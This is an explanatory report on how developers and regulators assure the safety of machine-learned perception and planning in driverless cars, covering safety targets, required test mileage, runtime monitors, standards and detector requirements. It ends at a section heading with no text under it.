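# Assurance of machine-learned components in fully automated driving

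## Learned components in a car without a driver

Fully automated driving is driving by a machine with no human ready to take over. The automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. In today's robotaxis, much of that software is learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Assurance means giving good reasons to believe that such a system is safe enough to use. The learned parts make this hard because nobody can read a trained network line by line and compare it with a description of what it should do. Developers therefore rely heavily on monitors, which check the output of the learned software while the car is moving.

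### A pedestrian crossing at night

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 40 km/h along a wet street after dark. Thirty metres ahead, a person in a dark coat steps off the kerb onto a crossing.

The first stage is sensing, which many robotaxis do with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in US cities, describes what each sensor adds: lidar gives precise three-dimensional shape, cameras detect signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain or fog that would blind a camera. A dark coat at night gives the camera little contrast, so lidar, which supplies its own light, matters more than usual in this case.

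Perception turns these signals into a description of the scene, for example a pedestrian at this position walking left at this speed. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses the path and speed the car will follow, which here should mean braking. Control converts that plan into steering and brake commands.

Perception was the first of these steps to depend on learning, because no hand-written rule reliably finds pedestrians in camera images. Prediction and planning have followed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and another predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Control often still relies on conventional engineering, with equations that an engineer can analyse.

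At 40 km/h the car covers 11 metres every second. If computing and building brake pressure take half a second, and the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared on the wet road, it needs about 18 metres to stop. It has 30 metres, and it would cover the spare 12 in a little over one second, so perception can miss the pedestrian for that long and the car can still stop in time. If the miss lasts two seconds and the pedestrian is still in the way, the car hits them at about 36 km/h.

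### Who is there to catch the error

Whether a human can step in during that second depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering association, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define the levels in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). The levels run from 0 to 5 and are based on the role each feature leaves to the human.

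- **Level 2:** the feature steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and does the rest.
- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving in set conditions, such as dense freeway traffic, but a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it.
- **Level 4:** the system also handles its own failures, within stated limits. A ride-hailing car that works inside a mapped boundary is the standard example.
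- **Level 5:** the same, without the limits. ISO/SAE's example is a car whose owner sends it to the airport to fetch relatives.

The levels describe the roles that people and machines are designed to have, not how well they perform them. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is running still has the role of driver. Similarly, Level 4 means that the system must deal with a failure, but doesn't specify how well it does so.

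A Level 4 system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends it to drive. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California in August, describes a wide domain that includes freeways, city streets and rural roads, all speed limits, day and night, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice widely covers the road. If a car meets conditions outside its current limits, Waymo intends it to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a car that cannot safely continue.

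An operational design domain can also shrink. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving on November 11, 2026, after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, including those outside California. Freeways had been part of the August domain, so stating a domain does not prove that the car can handle everything in it. Waymo could keep operating in a smaller domain, but a Level 5 system would have no restricted domain to fall back on and would have to handle both construction zones and snow. Most of the evidence on driverless safety comes from Level 4 services, and it supports claims only about their domains.

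Removing the human driver also changes what engineers can learn from each mile. When Waymo tests with a trained driver on board, that driver may take over at any time, and the company notes in its filing that takeovers are more likely in atypical traffic. Supervised miles therefore provide the least evidence about the situations where the software is most likely to struggle. Waymo argues that there is no substitute for driverless miles. The company has an interest in saying so because it has driven so many of them, but its reasoning is sound. Once a test driver brakes for a pedestrian in a dark coat, nobody observes what the car would have done, and engineers can only reconstruct it in simulation. Without a driver, if the software misses the pedestrian, the error persists until another part of the system corrects it or the car reaches the crossing.

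A human driver also fills in whatever the instructions leave out. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of a goal to drive from York to London. A person given that goal supplies many unstated details, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how to interpret a policeman's wave. In a driverless car, the machine has to make those choices, and its training has to supply the basis for them.

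### Three ways of training

Supervised learning uses examples for which people or labelling tools have supplied the right answer. For perception, an example might be a camera image x and a label y that marks each pedestrian. Training adjusts the network f to make the average of some loss L(f(x), y) small. The loss measures the mismatch between output and label, so an error is a disagreement with the label. Unless engineers weight the loss, missing a pedestrian directly ahead can add no more to it than missing one standing well clear of the road.

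Imitation learning is supervised learning in which recorded human driving supplies the correct outputs. Here x is the situation on the road, y is the path the human driver took, and an error is a departure from that path. The size of the error is a rough measure of danger, since a path 30 centimetres further from the kerb than the human's may be harmless and a smaller departure can still hit a pedestrian. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that such distance measures on their own give limited evidence of safe driving. It also describes a problem specific to imitation learning, in which a small deviation can carry the car into situations that are rare in the recordings, where further errors build on the first.

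Reinforcement learning trains a planner without recorded answers. The planner acts, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each step. The usual mathematical model, also presented in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Training looks for behaviour that maximises the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Anything that lowers this total counts as an error. If the designers reward progress and penalise collisions but forget to penalise near misses, training does not treat passing close to a pedestrian at speed as an error.

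Developers can train a single planner by both imitation and reinforcement learning. Waymo relied for years on recordings of manual driving and now also trains its planner by reinforcement learning in simulation. Guan and colleagues find that reinforcement learning has been less common than imitation in research on learned driving, and most useful as an addition to it.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

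A modular system separates perception, prediction, planning and control into modules with defined outputs between them, which makes faults easier to trace. If a pedestrian is missing from the list of detected objects, the fault lies in perception or the sensors. But Guan and colleagues explain that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that information the planner needs can be lost each time one module passes its output to the next.

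An end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data into a path, and engineers train the whole network for the final driving task. The earliest versions turned a camera image directly into a steering command. Many recent ones have some intermediate structure, such as maps of occupied space or representations of individual objects, so "end-to-end" now refers more to how engineers trained a system than to its internal design.

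A modular system exposes a list of objects, a set of predictions and a path for assessors to check, while a pure end-to-end system may expose only the path. Waymo trains its components jointly but also has them produce explicit objects and road layout, partly so that a separate onboard layer can check each proposed path. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that claim. An object list is also limited evidence, because the path in a jointly trained network may depend on internal signals that the list leaves out, and so can be bad even when the list is correct.

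### Why ordinary verification falls short

Engineers verify conventional software against a specification. They specify, for example, that brake pressure must reach a given value within 150 milliseconds of a command, then check by inspection, testing or mathematical proof that the code complies. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) names four features of learned perception that hinder this process. The first three also apply to learned planners, which can likewise produce wrong outputs with high confidence.

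One difficulty in assuring learned components is that they lack a complete specification. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the training examples stand in for the definition, and they have gaps. Ferreira and colleagues mention a detector trained on summer scenes that must then detect people in winter clothes.

Trained networks are also hard to inspect. A network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and no particular group of them corresponds to a rule such as "stop for people on crossings" that a reviewer could check. When the network fails, engineers can often show which input it failed on but struggle to establish why. That makes it hard to know whether retraining has fixed the underlying fault or only the network's response to that input.

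The input space is also very large. A single colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 256 brightness values for each of three colours, can take about 10 to the power of 15 million forms. Almost all of these are meaningless noise, but there are still far too many possible street images to test, and a car receives many images a second from several cameras. A test set is therefore always a sample, and the situations it leaves out are mostly rare and strange ones.

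The last feature is confidence in wrong answers. Networks usually attach a score to each output, but Ferreira and colleagues caution that a wrong output can have a high score, so low scores cannot be relied on to flag every error. They describe a network trained on a well-known set of street scenes that has no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, any label the network gives it will be wrong, and the score will not necessarily drop.

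Testing before release still finds many faults, but it cannot show that none remain. Ferreira and colleagues therefore turn to protection that works while the car is driving.

### Monitor, fallback and safety case

A monitor is a component that checks, during driving, whether another component's output is safe to use. Ferreira and colleagues describe a simple one from industrial robotics, which compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects and acts if the margin is too small. Such a rule is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely, which is much of a monitor's appeal. On a public road the same rule is too crude, because a car that braked hard for every detected object would hardly be usable. A monitor that can tell a pedestrian from a drifting plastic bag probably needs learned perception of its own, which brings back some of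 the difficulty of assuring a learned component. A trajectory checker is a monitor that checks the planner's proposed path. It can fail by accepting a dangerous path or by rejecting a safe one, and the second kind of failure is called a false intervention.

The fallback is the component or manoeuvre that takes over after a rejection. At Level 3 it can be a person. At Level 4 the system has to provide it and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, even after a complete power failure. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example in a fast freeway lane. Timing matters as much as the manoeuvre. In the crossing scene, a monitor that takes two seconds to notice the missed pedestrian is too late. So the useful measure is coverage, the share of hazardous errors that the monitor detects and the fallback then keeps from causing a crash.

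A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that the robotaxi is acceptably safe on the streets of one city, by day and night, measured against an agreed target. Narrower claims support it, and each needs its own evidence. For the crossing, these might be that perception finds pedestrians in the dark at 30 metres, that the monitor catches most perception failures, and that the brakes then stop the car in time. The case also needs a claim, easily left out, that the darkness and rain that make perception fail do not make the monitor fail too. If they do, the result is a common-cause failure, and the monitor provides no backup.

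The question is whether this kind of argument can hold for a car with no driver. Monitors and fallbacks would have to make up for what verification cannot show about learned perception, planners trained on human driving, and planners trained by reinforcement learning. A further question is where these three need different evidence.

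## Setting the safety target and the driving needed to show it

The target in a robotaxi's safety case may be a rate, such as deaths per mile, which the developer can compare with road data, or a standard of conduct, such as driving as well as a careful human would. A car can meet one and miss the other, and the choice of target also affects how much driving the developer needs as evidence.

### Forms of target

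The most intuitive target is for the car to crash less often than human drivers do, but it is difficult to choose which human drivers to compare it with. A national average includes drunk drivers, old cars without modern crash protection, and rural roads where a city robotaxi never goes. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, warns manufacturers in its guidance on the EU rules that it is hard to isolate the crash data that match a particular operational design domain. Databases also record severity in different ways, and there is little data on the worst crashes.

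Even a well-matched average does not show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers on some set of streets kill eight car occupants and two pedestrians over a given distance, and robotaxis kill two occupants and four pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall from ten to six, but pedestrian deaths double. Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no crash, such as when a robotaxi delays an ambulance. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, told developers to fix a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews.

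A mean time between failures is the average time a system runs before it fails, the inverse of its failure rate. Engineers like it because they can divide it among components. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), of the Israeli driving-technology company Mobileye, accept that a self-driving car should run at least as long between failures as human drivers do, but deny that this is enough. Human averages include illegal and careless driving, so they are a low standard for a machine that cannot get drunk or send a text. People also owe each other a duty of care, whatever their crash record. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore also require the developer to eliminate unreasonable risk and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

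In a hypothetical fleet with half the human death rate, all the fatal crashes happen because the cars fail to recognise people in wheelchairs. If the developer knew about the fault and left it in, few people would call the cars acceptably safe, despite the low average death rate. Mobileye has an interest in this argument because it promotes its own formal rules for separating reasonable from unreasonable risk, but the wheelchair example holds whichever rules a regulator prefers.

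A mean time between failures also depends on what counts as a failure, and Mobileye argues that perception and planning need different definitions. Perception errors are matters of fact, because people will agree on whether there is a car ahead. They may disagree about whether a robotaxi should yield at an intersection, so somebody has to decide how much risk is reasonable before anyone can count planning failures. On a residential street lined with parked cars, for example, the safest planner would crawl along in case a child ran out, and it would block the traffic behind it.

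The contrast is less clear than Mobileye suggests. The company counts only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash, and whether an error does so depends on the rest of the car. In the night-time crossing scene, missing the pedestrian for one second is harmless, but missing them for two is not. A planner that approached the crossing more slowly would change how long the car could miss the pedestrian without harm.

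A target of "absence of unreasonable risk" addresses known, avoidable hazards that an average can hide. But it sets no numerical limit, so two assessors can read the same safety case and disagree about what is reasonable. Neither can tell from a design review whether the remaining risk is one death or ten per 100 million miles.

The standard of a careful and competent driver excludes drunk and distracted people from the comparison. No crash database records which drivers were careful and competent, so each manufacturer has to define such a driver itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed clarification to UN guidance under which manufacturers may use a reference driver, a comparison of behaviours, or some combination, with no approach presumed better. Two manufacturers could then use different measures to meet the same standard. The standard is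 also undemanding where machines have an advantage, since a car with lidar should detect someone in a dark coat at 30 metres on a wet night even though a careful human may well not.

### What regulators require now

The newest international rules combine the last two targets. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two matching texts on automated driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, which summarizes the January draft, their central principle is that the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

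The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation differ in legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The UN Regulation binds the parties that apply it, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a different group, including the United States, China and Canada, whose members each decide whether to write it into national law. Both texts cover Level 3 and above.

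Under either one, the manufacturer submits a safety case. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations and other test environments are credible, fit a data recorder, and keep monitoring the cars after release. The draft template gives neither a required death rate nor a required mileage. The US law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the template's performance requirements are qualitative, for example that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No amount of testing could prove that a car meets this requirement, so the manufacturer has to argue in the safety case how close the car comes.

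As of December 2026, the binding regulation is not yet in force, though UN News expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the June vote. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The EU has had its own rules since 2022. Under its type-approval system, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 combines specific scenarios with a general limit on risk. In one scenario, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. A robotaxi that did not detect a walking pedestrian for two seconds at 40 km/h, as in the crossing scene, would fail this scenario.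 The manufacturer must define its own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and a footnote gives an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

That footnote gives a rare official number, but the Joint Research Centre explains that it comes from aggregate EU accident data and takes no account of how competent, careful drivers perform. The regulation directs manufacturers to consider this where data exist. They may choose another metric, such as injuries or collisions, if they can show that it does not lower safety compared with similar services. The rules also limit each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that limit with automated valet parking, where cars move at 30 km/h or less, but does not lift it for robotaxis.

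Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the careful and competent driver as its standard of conduct. It also sets a statistical standard by requiring safety principles that make the roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. Under the timetable the government announced in June 2025, small passenger pilots are due from spring 2026 and the full scheme is due to take effect in the second half of 2027.

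China began a national pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles in November 2023. Manufacturers and operators apply together, and vehicles that pass testing and a safety assessment may run in limited areas. The UN Regulation does not bind China, but Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that China planned its own consultation on the global template and might adopt it domestically.

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and mirrors. Claims Journal reported in July that NHTSA expects to produce the first federal standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members of the 1998 agreement behind the global template should start a process to adopt all or part of the template, or explain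 in writing why they cannot. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the template's text into its regulations.

Two cars without steering wheels show how self-certification works. Amazon's Zoox asked NHTSA for an exemption from the rules on human controls and in July 2026 received permission to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years. Tesla instead certified its Cybercab itself. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that by 4 September NHTSA was investigating the basis for certifying up to 1,000 of the cars. Neither process establishes how well the software drives. NHTSA judged the Zoox vehicle as safe as a conventional vehicle that meets the waived standards, but added reporting requirements so that it could check the automated driving.

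Developers can also follow UL 4600, a voluntary standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision, now in its third edition (March 2023). The standard lists hazards and topics that a safety case must address. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show whether the safety case's assumptions still hold once the cars are on the road. It prescribes no crash rate or minimum mileage, so a developer who follows it completely still has to choose a target and defend it.

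### The distance needed to support a rate

Suppose a car causes a death with probability r in each mile, the same for every mile and independent of all the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). A developer who wants confidence C that the true rate is no higher than r must drive far enough that a car with exactly that rate would have had at most a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C gives

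n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means a car worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular car meets the target.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gives the best-known example. It uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, automated cars would have to drive −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

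Newer US death rates hardly change the required driving distance. It rises as the human death rate falls, from 250 million miles at NHTSA's 2024 estimate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles to 283 million at its estimate of 1.06 for the first half of 2025.

If k deaths occur during the test, the developer must drive far enough that a car with rate r would have k or fewer deaths only 5% of the time. For the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, the 3.00 in the numerator becomes 4.74 after one death and 6.30 after two. The table applies this to deaths and to the much higher injury and crash rates that Kalra and Paddock used.

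| US benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no events | Miles with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, Kalra and Paddock | 1.09 | 275 million | 435 million |
| Deaths, 2024 estimate | 1.20 | 250 million | 395 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 6.2 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 2.5 million |

A test programme can drive the under 4 million miles needed to test a claim about injuries, but the result supports only that claim. Extending it to deaths assumes that robotaxis have about as many injuries per death as human drivers do. That may not hold, because a learned system might avoid nearly all minor collisions but fail badly in a few fast ones.

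Safe cars can also fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the human average has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even one ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, when it really is, takes more than 10 billion miles, because it requires enough deaths to tell two similar rates apart.

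The EU's indicative figure poses a similar problem. Dividing 3.00 by 10⁻⁷ gives 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, the annual registration limit for one type, would take about four and a half years to drive that long at twelve hours a day. Because the figure is per hour, its strictness also depends on speed. At an average of 30 miles per hour, it amounts to about 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the US rate. At 60 miles per hour on a freeway, it is twice as strict.

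Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, so distances of this size are achievable. But it drove them on public roads, after deciding that its cars were safe enough to be there. A developer seeking approval for a new system has no such record. The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, which is doubtful when the developer keeps retraining the software.

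Supervised tests produce a quicker statistic, the number of times a human driver takes over. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) modelled the trend in takeovers over 51 months of Waymo's tests. Zhao and colleagues (2020) call forecasts from such models useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. Takeovers can become rarer because test drivers trust the software more or the routes are easier, with no change in how often the software would have crashed.

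### The limits of testing and the use of prior evidence

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, described this problem before robotaxis existed, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aircraft designers wanted failure rates around 10⁻⁹ per hour for critical systems, or about one failure in 114,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli also considered the shortcut of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, which is valid only if the programs fail independently. To test that, engineers must look for joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they could not measure in the first place.

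Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor initially treats every value of a system's failure rate λ as equally plausible, then observes t hours without failure. The updated probability density for λ is te^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over that density gives one half. After 10,000 hours without failure, the assessor can therefore expect only a 50% chance that the system will run another 10,000 hours without failing.

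The problem is milder for cars, because the EU's figure is a hundred times less strict than 10⁻⁹ per hour and a large fleet builds up hours faster than an airliner programme. However, Zhao and colleagues note that developers may aim to be a hundred or a thousand times safer than the average human driver. Showing a rate a hundred times below Kalra and Paddock's would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

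Littlewood and Strigini's even chance assumes that the assessor starts with no view of the failure rate. An assessor of a real car already has evidence from design reviews, simulation results and verified components. Bayesian inference can include this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before road testing begins. But nobody can justify a complete distribution, and when the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the parts the assessor had to invent.

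Conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Zhao and colleagues extend to cars, needs much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car already meets some strict engineering goal ε. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. With no failures, the worst prior places all of θ exactly at ε and the rest of the belief just above p, the rate that the developer wants to rule out. The distance needed for a final confidence c is then approximately

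n = [ln(c / (1 − c)) − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

In this example, p is Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundredth of that, and c is 95%. If the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets ε, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. At 50% confidence it is 273 million, so the prior makes almost no difference, and at 10% it rises to 476 million. At 95% no road testing is necessary, because the assessor already has the confidence that testing was meant to provide.

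Zhao and colleagues also set a lower limit on the possible failure rate, since tyres and engines can fail even in a car with perfect software. Their illustrative figure is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. After a death, the most pessimistic prior places the assessor's 90% belief at that limit, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily in favour of the car being unsafe. With the same numbers, their theorem then requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million for the classical calculation. The method reduces the mileage needed by a developer with strong prior evidence and no recorded deaths, but can greatly increase it otherwise.

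### Why developers turn to monitors

Nobody can yet prove that a learned planner's design is correct. To justify a prior confidence of 90%, Zhao and colleagues therefore look to the parts of the car that engineers can verify, especially monitors with a simple job such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Conventional verification applies to monitors that avoid learned functions. The history of similar systems indicates how often such verification is right, and simulation without failures can add to the confidence.

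This evidence supports the belief that the monitor meets its specification. The much stronger belief that the whole car is a hundred times safer than a human driver follows only if the specification covers nearly every way the learned parts could kill someone.

A monitor also lets the developer split the target. The Joint Research Centre accepts arguments that divide a failure rate among several shortcomings, provided harm results only when they occur together and the architecture makes them sufficiently independent. If the target is one fatal error per 100 million miles, a planner that makes a potentially fatal error every 100,000 miles can meet it with a monitor and fallback that handle 99.9% of those errors. By the same formula, the developer could support the planner's rate with 300,000 miles free of such errors, and the 99.9% figure with 3,000 errors that the monitor and fallback all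 handled.

The 3,000 errors must resemble those the planner makes in traffic. If the planner makes one error per 100,000 miles, collecting them on the road would take 300 million miles, slightly more than Kalra and Paddock called for. Developers therefore generate errors in simulation or insert faults, and must argue that a monitor that catches these artificial errors will also catch the ones made in traffic.

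## Writing requirements for a learned component and testing it before release

Engineers who train a pedestrian detector need to know how far away it must find a person, how often it may miss one, and in what conditions. They cannot test the detector against a target for the whole vehicle, such as one fatal error per 100 million miles. Safety engineers therefore break the vehicle's target into narrower requirements until each applies to a single component.

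### From a crossing to a camera frame

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Bosch and the University of York, does this for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The hazard is that the car fails to stop for someone on the crossing. The safety goal, a requirement on the whole vehicle that counters the hazard, is that the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing. This goal would apply equally to a car with no learned software.

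The required detection distance depends on how early the car must decide to stop. Gauerhof and colleagues put the comfortable stopping distance for a car travelling at 60 km/h on a damp road at around 50 metres, so the detector must identify any pedestrian on the crossing, or within a metre of it, when the car is 50 metres away. Their arithmetic is loose, because they assume that comfortable braking slows the car by 20 km/h every second, which would stop it in three seconds and 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking. The requirement still works, because the other 25 metres give the car 1.5 seconds to confirm the detection and start braking. But a safety case should state that allowance, since a slower computer would use it up.

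The camera takes 30 images a second, and the detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five. If computing and building brake pressure take half a second, as in the earlier night-time example, the detector could miss the pedestrian for another full second, or 30 frames in a row, and the car could still stop comfortably. The limit is stricter than braking requires because of the tracking component, which receives the detections. This component ignores changes lasting a single frame, so one missed frame does no harm, but a car with a different tracking component would need a different limit. The detector must also place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

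These requirements must hold throughout the operational design domain, which here is UK roads in daylight and varying weather. For a learned detector, the data must therefore meet requirements too. The images must come from a camera like the car's own, mounted in a similar position, and show the kinds of crossings and pedestrians found in Britain. They must cover a "sufficient range" of weather, lighting, people, distances, partly hidden pedestrians and the effects of known equipment faults. Night is outside this domain, so meeting every requirement would not show that the detector can recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat after dark.

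It is hard to collect sufficient data because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists six conditions for a stop-sign detector: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to it. With three or four levels each, they make 1,728 combinations, and the data should include every combination that can occur. Pedestrians vary far more than stop signs. Adding ten kinds of clothing, five age groups and four poses would raise the number to 345,600, and that would cover only the categories someone had thought to include.

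### Where the chain breaks

Engineers can check each requirement so far against the one above it, but they cannot check the step from "identify pedestrians" to a trained network this way, because no complete definition of a pedestrian exists. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) cites evidence that rules only partly capture human categories like this one, and that the rest has to come from examples.

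A training set is a poor substitute for the missing specification. A rule such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than ten metres" covers every possible obstacle, including ones nobody has seen, whereas a training set covers only its own examples. A training set that faithfully reflects ordinary traffic may also contain very few dangerous situations. Salay and Czarnecki point out that training does not count as verification, because it fits the network to the examples. The network's agreement with those examples is therefore not independent evidence.

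Engineers can still write partial specifications that a program can check, such as a rule that a pedestrian cannot move five metres between two frames. These rules catch absurd outputs, but a detector can satisfy all of them and still miss a person.

### How three standards divide the problem

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, through hardware faults or mistakes in design. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible harm, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and whether a driver or someone else could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding. For software, the standard lists methods, such as code reviews and particular kinds of test, and recommends them more strongly at higher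 levels, but it sets no failure rate. The principle is that rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

That principle depends on methods that engineers can apply. Salay and Czarnecki assessed the standard's 83 software methods, weighting strongly recommended methods more heavily. If engineers could understand a network's inner workings but had no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would still apply. If they had a specification but could not understand the network, 97% of the testing methods would still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods would. Inspections and walkthroughs, in which people read through the implementation, are among the methods that would no longer apply.

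A learned pedestrian detector has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that case, but a method that is usable with both problems must also be usable with each one alone. So at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. These percentages count methods, not the faults each would find, so they don't measure how much assurance is lost. But they show that a developer cannot establish that the detector is safe just by following the standard's list.

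ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. These hazards occur when a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in ways the developer could foresee. Developers look for scenarios that trigger these hazards, reduce the risk in those they find, and try to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios they haven't found. The standard requires numerical acceptance criteria, which ISO 26262 does not require for software, but each developer has to derive its own.

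ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance on AI components. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. Its scope covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. ISO has marked it for revision since February 2026.

A failure to detect a pedestrian could fall under any of three standards, depending on the cause. If a memory fault corrupted the image, ISO 26262 applies. If a working camera could not gather enough light, ISO 21448 applies. If the image showed the person clearly but the training data contained too few dark coats, ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest fit. Engineers may struggle to tell the last two cases apart, since a network trained on more dark images might have coped with the poor light.

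Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that engineers should separate the risks specific to AI from those any car faces on an open road. For example, a pedestrian may step out from between two parked vehicles as an automated car passes. If nobody specified that parked vehicles can hide people, the car may drive too fast to stop, whether its software was written by hand or trained. Engineers should first require the whole vehicle to respond to pedestrians it cannot yet see. That leads to a requirement specific to AI, that the training data must include labelled hidden areas.

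This separation lets engineers analyse the vehicle's behaviour once and use the result under all three standards. It also stops them from trying to fix a missing vehicle requirement by collecting more images. It works less well for recognition itself, because errors can depend on both the open road and the network. For example, people on the road wear clothes that no developer anticipated, and the network determines how badly a detector responds to them. Nolte and colleagues accept that the two kinds of uncertainty interact. Their case study is hypothetical.

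ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the vehicle-level requirements already exist, and researchers have not yet agreed how to derive a network's performance figures from them. No accepted calculation gets from a vehicle-level figure such as one death per 100 million miles to a network-level figure such as one missed frame in five, so engineers rely on judgement.

### The stages of AMLAS

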